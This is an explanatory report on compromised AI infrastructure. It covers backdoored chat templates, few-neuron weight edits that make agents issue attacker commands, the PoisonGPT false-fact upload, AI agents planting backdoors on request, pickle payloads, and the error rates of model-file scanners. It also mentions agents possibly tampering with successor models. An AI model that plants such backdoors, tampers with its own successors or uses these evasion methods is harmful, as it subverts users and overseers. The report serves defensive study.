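# How compromised AI infrastructure changes model behaviour, and which checks detect it

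## What has to stay intact for a model to behave as its developers intended?

A large language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A model's answers depend on its training, during which developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the output suits them. After training, the answers also depend on the files that hold those numbers, the software that loads them, the instructions an operator puts before the user's question, and the chips that do the arithmetic. An attacker who changes any of these may change the answers without touching the training. A system has AI integrity if nobody has changed it secretly or without authority.

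This worry predates AI. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the software security company Semgrep, recalls computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture. Thompson described a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into something a machine can run, that secretly planted a way in for intruders in every program it compiled, including later versions of the compiler. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed this.

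### The parts, from training to answer

A firm that wants a coding assistant for its programmers might download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run, and adapt it to the firm's own code rather than train one from scratch. Commercial products start this way too. Cursor, which sells AI programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says 85% of the compute went into additional training.

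A model is a network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how much one unit's output counts in the next unit's calculation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) explains that the model's knowledge is spread across all the weights, so no single line in the file stops the assistant from printing a password, and the firm cannot check for that behaviour by reading the file. Semgrep points out that nobody can yet come close to describing everything a model does, though a patient engineer can do this for an ordinary program even without its source code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that when the firm trains the model further, it either changes the weights directly or adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can alter behaviour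 while the base weights stay the same.

A model file stores the weights between uses. Software creates the file through serialization, which converts objects into a form from which it can rebuild them later. Some file formats hold little besides numbers, but others, most notably Python's pickle, can also carry instructions that a computer executes when it opens the file.

To fetch and open the file, the firm installs packages, which are bundles of other people's code. These packages depend on further packages, and the Coalition for Secure AI concedes that practitioners cannot reasonably keep track of them all. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes the usual routine, in which a firm picks a repository and a model, installs the packages, loads the model, checks that it fits the local data and hardware, trains it further, tests and optimises it, saves it, and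 deploys it. The repository is usually a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that hosts models for download.

The file the firm finds on the hub is often a conversion made by someone other than the developer. Developers typically release weights at full numerical precision, and other people then quantize them, rounding the numbers so that the model runs on cheaper machines. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the dominant format for such conversions, across about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. Users tend to read a high download count as a sign of safety. A further step, compilation, translates the model's calculation into instructions for particular chips. Conversion can change behaviour even when everyone involved is honest. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists the rounding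 errors of quantization, along with random noise and hardware faults, among the ordinary disturbances that may weaken a model's safety behaviour.

When a programmer types a request, the firm's system prompt goes in front of it, with instructions such as "follow the house style" and "never reveal credentials". The chat template, a small program that comes with the model, arranges the system prompt, the request and the earlier conversation into the layout used in training. In a GGUF file, the template is stored beside the weights. It runs every time anyone uses the model, although most people think of it as mere formatting. The tokenizer then cuts the text into fragments, called tokens, and replaces each with a number, because the model calculates only with numbers. A tampered tokenizer can split a dangerous string differently, so that the model receives different input from what the developer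 tested. Finally, the hardware, with its drivers and firmware, holds the weights in memory and does the model's calculations.

This list of nine parts is workable but incomplete. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also include the tools a model can use, the documents it can look up and any program that edits its answer before delivery. The sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, belongs on the list too. When they raised it from 0 to 0.7 on one small model, a third of the outputs changed. The list leaves out training data only because that data acts through the weights.

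### Hashes and signatures

The firm can easily check whether a file has changed by using a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. If the developer publishes the hash, the firm can compute its own from the downloaded copy and compare the two. An attacker who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the published hash. To guard against this, the developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. Manifests and attestation build on hashes and signatures. A manifest lists the expected hash of every part of a deployment, and attestation provides a signed statement, rooted in the hardware, about what a machine is running.

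NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance that security agencies from several countries issued in March 2026, warns that both checks verify a file only against its source and miss anything that happened before publication. If an intruder has already corrupted the weights on a developer's systems, the developer will unknowingly sign them. A changed hash also doesn't show whether an edit was malicious. When Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without changing any of the model's decisions, the prompt still failed the hash check.

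### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A rival who copies the firm's tuned weights breaches confidentiality, and someone who takes the assistant offline breaches availability. Someone who quietly alters the assistant breaches its integrity, even if it stays online and its weights stay secret, and the firm may not know.

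Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider integrity the neglected aim of the three. Companies already work to prevent outages because outages cost money, and the research organisation RAND has published a threat model and a defensive framework for the theft of weights. Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for integrity. This somewhat understates existing work, since the Coalition for Secure AI and the joint guidance both catalogue threats to integrity and countermeasures.

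Banerjee and Aarne usefully distinguish sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. For example, a sabotaged assistant would write clumsy code, whereas a subverted one would write good code containing a deliberate vulnerability. Owners tend to discover sabotage because it lowers scores on capability tests they run anyway, but subversion need not lower any score. Banerjee and Aarne rank the forms of subversion by sophistication, starting with a systematic political slant, which an evaluator can find by asking enough political questions. Backdoors come next, followed by secret loyalties, in which a model works for a hidden party across many situations without needing a trigger. The terminology is not settled, however. The joint guidance classifies degrading a model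 as "availability poisoning", whereas Banerjee and Aarne count it as an attack on integrity.

Banerjee and Aarne expect most attacks to come through poisoned training data. They rate direct tampering with finished weights lower because they consider it easy to catch. Crude edits leave tell-tale zeros or a sudden jump in the model's error, and developers keep saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and record the error for each. That reasoning holds for the company that trained the model, but the firm in the example has one downloaded file and no history to compare it with. Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for the model swap, in which an attacker trains a corrupted model elsewhere and replaces the genuine one with it. They recommend signed checkpoints and a verified record of origin at every stage to guard against this.

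### Four outcomes of a compromise

An attack on the firm's assistant can steal data without changing the weights, the prompt or the assistant's answers. An attacker can hide code in a model file, and when the firm loads the file, the code searches the machine for card numbers or passwords and sends them to the attacker. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes payloads of this kind. In 2024, according to NCSC New Zealand, users of a compromised AI library unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency. The guidance does not mention any change in a model's answers.

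A model's behaviour can also change when someone alters its instructions but not its weights. Fogel and colleagues give an example very close to the firm's, in which a developer downloads a quantized coding assistant with a modified chat template. Whenever a task description contains a certain ordinary phrase, the template adds an instruction to write code that harvests credentials. The weights are bit-for-bit identical to the genuine ones, but the model follows the added instruction, which the developer never sees.

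An attacker can also put a backdoor in the model's weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, which can be a phrase, a meaningless string of characters or some feature of the setting. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case, set in 2028, in which a coding agent introduces exploitable bugs only into code that bears the marks of American software. The agent keeps its bug rate within the normal range for AI-written code, and nobody finds out for nine months. The modified template also has a trigger, and its discoverers rightly call it a backdoor, but it can be fixed by restoring a clean template, whereas the coding agent needs new weights.

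Sources disagree on whether anyone has planted a backdoor in the weights of a widely used open model. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in such models. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a well-known Chinese open-weight model. They say users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. If their account is right, Semgrep's statement is too strong.

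The remaining outcome is a broad change in the model's dispositions, which affects its behaviour across many kinds of request without any trigger. For example, the model may slant its answers towards one government's view or favour one company's products whenever the chance arises. The firm's assistant might recommend a particular supplier's insecure library across many projects, and each recommendation would look like an ordinary mistake.

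### Whether tampering counts as misalignment

AI alignment is, roughly, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers disagree about whether all of this counts as alignment failure, partly because they mean different things by "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that differ over what has to be aligned, and to what. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do. The backdoored assistant fails that standard, however the failure came about. "Takeover avoidance" concerns models that optimise for undesirable effects in the real world. A template that adds an extra instruction hardly fits that description, though a lasting disposition to advance an attacker's aims plausibly does. "Social judiciousness" covers the whole deployed system and its setting,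 and it counts malicious use by powerful actors among the sources of failure, so it includes tampering fairly easily.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies harms partly by who intends them. Misuse is when a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment is when the system knowingly causes such harm itself. The firm's programmer meant no harm, and the person who did is neither the user nor the developer. The paper defines "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that training has made instinctive, so a backdoor in the weights could count as misalignment. Shah and colleagues add that their categories overlap and leave gaps, and a tampered model seems to be one of the harder cases to place.

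The main objection to the label "alignment failure" is that the developer's training may have worked. The developer's copy behaves well, and somebody corrupted a different copy on the way to the firm. The label would lead people to improve the training when they should be checking signatures and asking who had permission to overwrite the file. The argument for the label is that the firm's programmers never use the developer's copy. The system they use pursues ends that its developer did not choose, and it makes little difference to them that a better-behaved version exists elsewhere.

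Whether a compromised model counts as misaligned depends on what the attack changed. Theft that leaves the model unchanged is a security breach but not an alignment failure on any of these definitions. If the instructions are altered, the deployed system is misaligned in the everyday sense, but the model inside it is not. Fogel and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it easier to exploit this way. A backdoor in the weights or a broad change of dispositions alters the model itself, so calling the model misaligned is defensible, especially after a broad change. The terms are still used loosely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies models with planted triggers under "deceptive alignment", a term that Jha and colleagues trace to a different fear, that an AI would hide long-term objectives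 until humans can no longer interfere.

The label also depends on whose intentions count. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a user who wanted the refused answer might see that training as damage. Semgrep remarks that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem." Judging a system by its integrity avoids this disagreement, because integrity depends only on whether somebody changed the system secretly or without authority. However, the model's answers alone may not show whether that happened. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that acquire trigger-dependent bad behaviour from their training data without anybody planting it, so a firm that catches its assistant misbehaving on one kind of request can't tell from that alone whether to look for an intruder or a flaw in the training.

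## How does editing or replacing a model's weights change what it does?

A model file is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy can change some of them and pass the file on, and the altered model will load and run much like the original. An attacker who changes the right weights can alter one behaviour with little effect on the others. An attacker with more resources can replace all the weights.

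### Why benchmark scores can miss an edit

Many of a model's neurons, the simple units it is made of, are almost inactive on ordinary text. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) silenced groups of these neurons and compared the model's next-token predictions before and after. They used KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and rises as they differ more. Silencing 128 neurons in a single layer barely changed the predictions of two of the models they studied, with an average divergence below 0.001.

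If an attacker edits one of these quiet neurons so that it activates only when a chosen cue appears, the model's other answers hardly change. A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of test questions. If none of the questions contains the cue, the score will be very close to the original model's. If one question in a thousand contains it, the cue can lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

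Zeng and colleagues also prove a bound on the side effects. Suppose that silencing the chosen neurons changes the model's predictions on some collection of ordinary text by an average KL divergence of at most κ. Under certain conditions, an attacker can then plant the new behaviour while keeping the edited model's predictions on that text within an average total variation distance of √(κ/2) + ε from the original's, where the attacker can make ε as small as desired. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of possible next tokens. For κ = 0.001, √(κ/2) is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

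The main condition is that the model's internal state differs enough with and without the cue. Simple classifiers could tell the two cases apart with over 96% accuracy on all three models in the study, so the condition looks realistic. But the bound is an average over text the attacker has considered, so it doesn't rule out occasional failures on other text.

The number of weights an edit changes doesn't reliably predict how much it harms a model's accuracy. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five language models to plant backdoors in other models, including an image classifier that initially classified 92.0% of ordinary pictures correctly. One edit changed 29,769 of the classifier's weights and cut its accuracy to 69.5%, while another changed 83,407 and cut it only to 90.5%.

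### One false fact in a public model

*PoisonGPT* (2023) is the best-known early demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, used a published editing method called ROME to change a single factual association in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a publisher name that dropped one letter from EleutherAI's.

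They compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a difference of 0.1% in accuracy. A hub that accepted the original on that test would therefore have accepted the copy. The small difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test about toxic language wouldn't be expected to detect a mistake about space history. They also argue, independently of this result, that a hub would have to think of a question for every falsehood somebody might plant, which nobody can do. A suspicious user can't check the weights by repeating the training either, because randomness in the hardware and software would produce different numbers, and the training would often cost too much.

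The episode did little harm. In a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". He said Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload, and that more coordination would have been useful. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted the model was malicious, so the case isn't evidence that the hub's checks would have found it. Mithril also had a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it was promoting a product for proving where models come from.

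PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could see the false answer, which was the only damage.

### A hidden command in an agent

An edited model can do more harm when it works as an agent, connected to software that runs the commands it writes. Zeng and colleagues' Lazarus method edits fewer than ten neurons so that the model issues a fixed command when an ordinary-looking phrase appears, either in the user's request or in material the agent reads while working. The main tests used a harmless command, but a real attacker's command would run with the agent's permissions. Even a short command can download a longer program, so the small size of the edit does little to limit the harm.

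The table gives the results for two open-weight models when the trigger appeared during the agent's work.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Planted command in triggered runs | Planted command in benign runs | KL divergence in benign runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | none observed | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | none observed | 0.0022 |
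| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | none observed | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | none observed | 0.0024 |

The edited layer in Nvidia's Nemotron model has more than 12,000 neurons. Twenty-three examples were enough to make the attack work almost every time on Nemotron, and the extra data mainly reduced the side effects. On Qwen, the extra data made the attack more reliable. Even the 51% figure should worry a user, since the command may need to run only once. The method also worked on a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it.

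The researchers measured these percentages by feeding the edited model the text of an earlier run and checking whether its predictions spelled out the whole command. For Nemotron, they also let the model write freely for up to two turns, and the command appeared in 98.9% of runs with the trigger in the request and 98.7% with the trigger in later material. In the second setting, it also appeared in 0.14% of the benign runs, or about three out of 2,169. This is consistent with the zero in the table, because a count of zero in 2,169 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. At that rate, an agent that handles thousands of jobs a week would issue several unexplained commands, which somebody reading the logs might notice.

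The triggers in the second setting were strings that occurred naturally in about half of the agents' sessions. A real attacker would probably want a rarer trigger. Zeng and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict better than chance whether the string would appear later in a session, because some kinds of task tend to produce it. Some of the edit's success may therefore come from the model detecting the type of task as well as the trigger.

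Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks", which is slightly too strong. They tested the clean Qwen model and two edited versions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. With one attempt at each Terminal-Bench task, the clean model completed 41 (46.6%) and each edited version completed 37 (42.1%), a difference that chance could easily explain. On AIME, the edited versions scored the same as the original or a little lower on every measure. The edits may have reduced the model's ability somewhat, but a user who compared one of these scores with a published figure would have no reason to suspect tampering.

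The attack also has a practical limit, because agent programs expect commands in different formats and a command in the wrong format does nothing. Making one edit work across several programs required 60 neurons. The edited Qwen model then produced the full command in 75% of triggered cases for one program, 26% for another, and 40% for a program whose format was not in the fitting data. The attack is much easier for someone who knows the victim's software than for someone who uploads a model without knowing which program will run it.

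### Edits made by AI agents

Planting a backdoor like this no longer takes a specialist. Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea of Lazarus to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found it in February 2026 after researchers set it to work on the problem. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents carry out the whole attack on models that read images. Three of these models screen images for unsafe content. After the edits, an almost invisible mark on an image made them label as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. Two other models answer questions about documents, and the mark made them give the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time.

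Each successful edit cost less than $30 and altered at most about 0.02% of the weights, and scores on unmarked images barely changed. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs.

In a stricter test by Wang and colleagues, five language models could read the target model's weights but could not run it or see any examples of its task. All five planted a backdoor in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six weights. Only Astra also succeeded on a language model with half a billion parameters that sorts news stories. It changed 0.02% of the weights, and accuracy on ordinary stories fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. The targets were small, and because the study reports on the edited models that were returned, it can't show how often a new request would succeed.

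### Whether precise edits leave clear signs

Banerjee and Aarne rate direct weight edits a lesser threat because they expect such edits to leave zeros in the file or cause a jump in the model's error. Those are signs of sabotage, but Lazarus is a method of subversion, so a developer who looked for them would probably miss it. It doesn't fill the file with zeros, and it needn't cause a visible jump in the error. The original Nemotron model produced the benign test runs, so the divergence of 0.0022 is also roughly how much the edited model's average prediction error rose on them.

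An attacker who skips the edit's final adjustment for side effects is more likely to be caught. Zeng and colleagues also tested this quicker version. On Nemotron, with the trigger in later material, the divergence reached 2.8 in short sessions and 6.9 in longer ones. A developer who records the error at each checkpoint, as Banerjee and Aarne assume, would almost certainly notice a divergence that large.

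Editing a model can also make it break when it is quantized, meaning its weights are rounded to lower precision. When Dabholkar and colleagues quantized their edited models, some of the backdoors survived, but several of the models started giving garbled or useless answers to ordinary inputs. The same rounding did not break the original models. A firm that saw this would have reason to ask where its copy came from.

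Banerjee and Aarne's argument is much stronger when somebody can compare the model with the original. Any edit then shows up as a difference, and a precise edit is unusual because it changes so few weights. When Wang and colleagues gave the news-sorting model ordinary training on clean data, more than 99.99% of its weights changed, whereas Astra's backdoor changed 0.02%. Honest developers rarely have a reason to alter so few weights, so a small and concentrated difference deserves attention even if every benchmark score is normal.

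A firm that downloads an official release can make this comparison if the developer's copy is available from a source it trusts. If the firm has downloaded somebody else's quantized conversion, rounding has already changed most of the numbers. Zeng and colleagues suggest comparing such files with the model the publisher says they came from. They reason that conversion and further training change the weights broadly, whereas their attack changes a few neurons by a large amount. The advice is sensible, but their detection experiments deliberately used no reference copy. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which announced the study, stresses that advanced AI agents can spot the anomalous weights. A detector in the study flagged 91.4% of edited test models and 9.7% of clean ones.

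So Banerjee and Aarne are right that comparing a model with a saved original exposes an edit, but they are too confident about error curves, at least where the attacker is careful. The threat's rank should also depend on what the attacker wants. Lazarus makes a model write one fixed command. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, which would require the model to judge, case by case, how to help a hidden party. None of these experiments suggests that a handful of neurons could produce that behaviour.

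### Replacing the whole checkpoint

Training a separate checkpoint to swap in takes more computing power than changing seven neurons, but it allows a far wider choice of behaviour. It could plausibly produce a coding agent that plants bugs, like the one in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional case.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanners a first line of defence against code hidden in a model file. But a replaced checkpoint may contain only numbers, so a scan for code would find nothing. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned checkpoints can still lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Further training by the victim may not remove a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted through fine-tuning persisted through later safety training.

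Comparing weights helps less with a replaced model than with a precise edit. If the genuine checkpoint is available, the replacement is obvious because nearly every weight differs. But if a publisher says it has fine-tuned a well-known model, nearly every weight should differ anyway, so the comparison can't show whether the publisher trained it honestly. In Wang and colleagues' news-sorting model, training on clean data changed more than 99.99% of the weights, and further training on poisoned data changed 99.84%. The poisoned model still sorted ordinary stories with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the clean one.

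Banerjee and Aarne are therefore right to fear replacement more than crude edits. Their main remedy, signed checkpoints, is better justified against replacement than against precise edits.

### Who could do it

Editing a model requires write access to its weights, so a person who uses it only through a chat window can't edit it. Anyone can edit an open-weight model on their own computer, but the hard part of the attack is getting somebody else to run the edited version.

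Republishers are well placed to attack users because they fully control the weights of the converted or fine-tuned copies they make. They don't need access to the victim's system prompt or computer, but they do have to guess which agent program the victim will use. A look-alike name, such as the one in PoisonGPT, may attract some careless users, but a republisher may not need to impersonate anyone, because many users expect conversions to come from third parties.

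The person most likely to edit or replace a closed model's weights is an insider, or an intruder using an insider's credentials. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely, because employees have legitimate access but risk prosecution. They single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have less authority but handle the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers overall, and nation-states can recruit insiders.

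An insider who changes a model's weights, unlike a republisher, can be exposed by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints, which the company probably keeps. To stay hidden, the insider has to alter those checkpoints too, or make the change after the last comparison. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend logs that nobody can rewrite unnoticed and strict control over who can access the weights. Zeng and colleagues add that companies should keep checking a model after receiving and verifying it, since someone may tamper with it later.

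Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents with their own goals among the attackers, since such agents might tamper with the models meant to succeed them. They thought that current models probably lacked the ability to do this. The experiments of November 2026 weaken that assessment, because several agents edited weights competently when researchers asked them to, although none did so on its own initiative.

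Criminals may not have adopted these methods yet. 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree on 12 November, in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, that nobody had observed a real attack using Lazarus. That is only mildly reassuring, because victims of this kind of backdoor can observe almost nothing until the trigger appears.

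## How can opening a malicious model file alter a model?

The edits described so far leave altered numbers in the model file. But a file can also store the developer's published numbers unchanged, along with a little code that changes the model once it is in memory. This works only with file formats that can carry code. The most common of these is Python's pickle.

### Why a pickle file can run code

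While a program uses a model, the model exists in memory as linked objects, including arrays of weights, settings, and the functions that calculate with them. Pickle can serialize almost any Python object because a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. A small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions in order. Most of them create something ordinary, such as a number or a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the instructions that matter for security as those that import a function or other object from a Python library, call it, or alter an existing object.

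Legitimate files need these instructions too. Some image-recognition models, for example, use a general-purpose Python function to fetch one part of their detector during loading. The interpreter treats that function the same way as one that runs commands on the computer, so whoever writes the file can call either. Security researchers have publicized the danger since 2011, and Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources.

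Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022. According to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the aim was to store and share weights in a way that couldn't execute arbitrary code. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the arrays, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file. The drawback is that the file doesn't contain the model's architecture, which is how its units connect, so users have to get that elsewhere, usually from a software library.

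### How much of the hub still uses pickle

In the most recent count, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

That is far below the 44.9% that Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) reported for March 2025 in *PICKLEBALL*, but they counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. Kellas and colleagues also judged formats by file extension, which can overcount. When Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspected files that the hub had no scan result for, they found that 580 did not need pickle. New popular models have probably moved away from pickle, but the older files can still be downloaded. In March 2025, repositories that offered only pickle accounted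 for more than 400 million downloads a month.

Pickle looks more common if one counts files. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that more than 1.3 million pickle files were uploaded over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. One repository can hold many files, and most uploads never become popular. Some of the pickle files don't contain a model. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of well-known language models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 3, with an extra pickle file that records the training settings. A firm that picks a repository because its weights are in safetensors may therefore still download a file that can run code.

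### From loading the file to a changed model

Suppose the firm from the earlier example downloads a pickle-based coding assistant. When a programmer loads it, Python runs the instructions in the file, including any that an attacker has added, before the assistant answers any questions. The added code runs with the permissions of the programmer's account, so it can read the files the programmer can read and use the network if the programmer can.

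The code can then attack the machine, for instance by stealing passwords, but the attacker doesn't know in advance how the machine will be set up. A firewall may block the connection the code needs, or the programmer may have loaded the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) argues that the model itself is a more dependable target. The model is always present when somebody loads its file, and a firewall won't block its answers because they are meant to reach users.

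Trail of Bits, a security company, calls its version of this attack Sleepy Pickle. The added code can overwrite some of the weights in memory. It can also leave the weights alone and replace the functions that pass text into and out of the model. Trail of Bits demonstrated three changes in behaviour:

- It made GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model, treat drinking bleach as a cure for flu. The added code changed a small number of weights, using a modified version of ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT.
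- It made a model record the private text that users submitted. When somebody later submitted a document containing a secret word, the model's output included everything it had recorded.
- It made a model that summarizes web pages add malicious links to its summaries.

These were proofs of concept, and Trail of Bits gives no success rates or measurements of side effects. The first demonstration is credible because it relies on an editing method that others had already tested. The other two hardly depend on the model, because code between the model and the user can add a link to any summary, however good the model is. In those two cases the weights stay correct even in memory, so it is more accurate to say that the attacker has changed the application than the model, although a user couldn't tell the difference.

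In 2025 Trail of Bits uploaded a file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not flag it. The file could download a different model from the internet and load it in place of the original. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* reports the test without disclosing the method. The substitute can be any model the attacker has trained, so the attacker can do far more than change one fact or add a few links.

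### What remains on disk

In the GPT-2-XL demonstration, the file stored the genuine weights, and loading it changed the copy in memory each time. Comparing the stored weights with the original would therefore have shown no difference, even though this check works very well against the precise edits in the previous section.

The exploit does leave a trace on the disk, although Trail of Bits says it leaves none. The added code makes up less than 0.1% of the pickle file, but it still changes the file's hash, so a firm that has a trustworthy hash of the original from the developer would notice the change. However, Trail of Bits points out that the code doesn't have to be in the model's own file. Any pickle file that the program loads alongside the model, such as a file of training settings, can contain the code instead, and the model file then passes every check because it is unchanged.

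Testing the loaded model may not help either. The code in the GPT-2-XL demonstration checked the computer's time zone and altered the model only if it met a condition. On a computer that didn't meet the condition, a tester would get normal answers to every question. The backdoors described earlier are triggered by a cue in the text instead, so a tester could set them off by chance.

### What malicious files have done in practice

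The malicious files found on Hugging Face attack the computer that opens them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models there whose files opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a remote attacker type commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. ReversingLabs had notified Hugging Face on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and then improved the scanner.

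ReversingLabs did not report any change in a model's behaviour, and these files were poorly suited to causing one. Loading failed shortly after the hidden code ran, so the victim would have got an error instead of a working model. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of a new method than an active campaign. Someone with remote access could have tampered with other models on the same machine, but there is no report that anyone did.

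*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger search with similar results. The researchers loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and recorded how each one interacted with the computer. They confirmed 23 as malicious, or about 0.03%. These files ran operating-system commands or opened reverse shells.

Attackers may have used a method like Sleepy Pickle without being detected. Digregorio and colleagues looked for unexpected use of files, networks and other programs, and explicitly excluded attacks on a model's predictions. Their system might not have flagged code that only rewrote some numbers in memory. Still, their result fits the other known cases, in which the payloads stole credentials, collected information about the machine or gave an attacker remote access. Criminals can profit from any of these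 without knowing who will use the model or for what, which may be why these payloads didn't target the model's answers.

### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

Several research groups have tested defences on roughly the same set of files, which Kellas and colleagues assembled from about 250 clean models and just over 80 malicious ones. The table shows each defence's error rate.

| Defence | How it decides | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Clean files flagged or blocked |
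|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| PickleScan | Mainly a list of forbidden functions | Ohayon and colleagues | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions | Digregorio and colleagues | 0% | 37.8% |
| SafePickle | Patterns learned from examples | Ohayon and colleagues | 7.0% | 39.2% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Short list of permitted functions | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 37.7% |
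| PickleBall | Permitted functions worked out for each library | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% |
| RE-MOAT | Unexpected effects on the computer | Digregorio and colleagues | 26.2% | 0% |

The collection is somewhat biased towards the defences. Existing scanners had found nearly all of its malicious files, so it contains few attacks of a new kind.

ModelScan and PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, check files against a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous. Trail of Bits argues that such a list can never be complete, because it would have to cover nearly every Python library. Scanners can also fail to find the pickle data inside a file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August, reported 22 ways in which five popular frameworks load pickle data. Existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. Liu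 and colleagues disclosed their findings to the vendors.

A scanner's error rate may also exclude files it can't process. On a larger benchmark of 1,051 files, Qin and colleagues report that PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it scanned. But it failed to scan at least seven of the 92 malicious files, all based on the work of Liu and colleagues. If those count as misses, its miss rate is at least 7.6%. ModelScan could process only 79.3% of the benchmark.

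PickleScan also raised false alarms on 28.7% of the clean files in that benchmark. False alarms make the hub's own labels hard to act on too. Of 8,859 popular pickle files with scan results, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 and found them all harmless. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a text classifier that 449 code repositories still referred to, although scanners had flagged it for running code during loading. Developers who have seen many false alarms have some reason to ignore further warnings.

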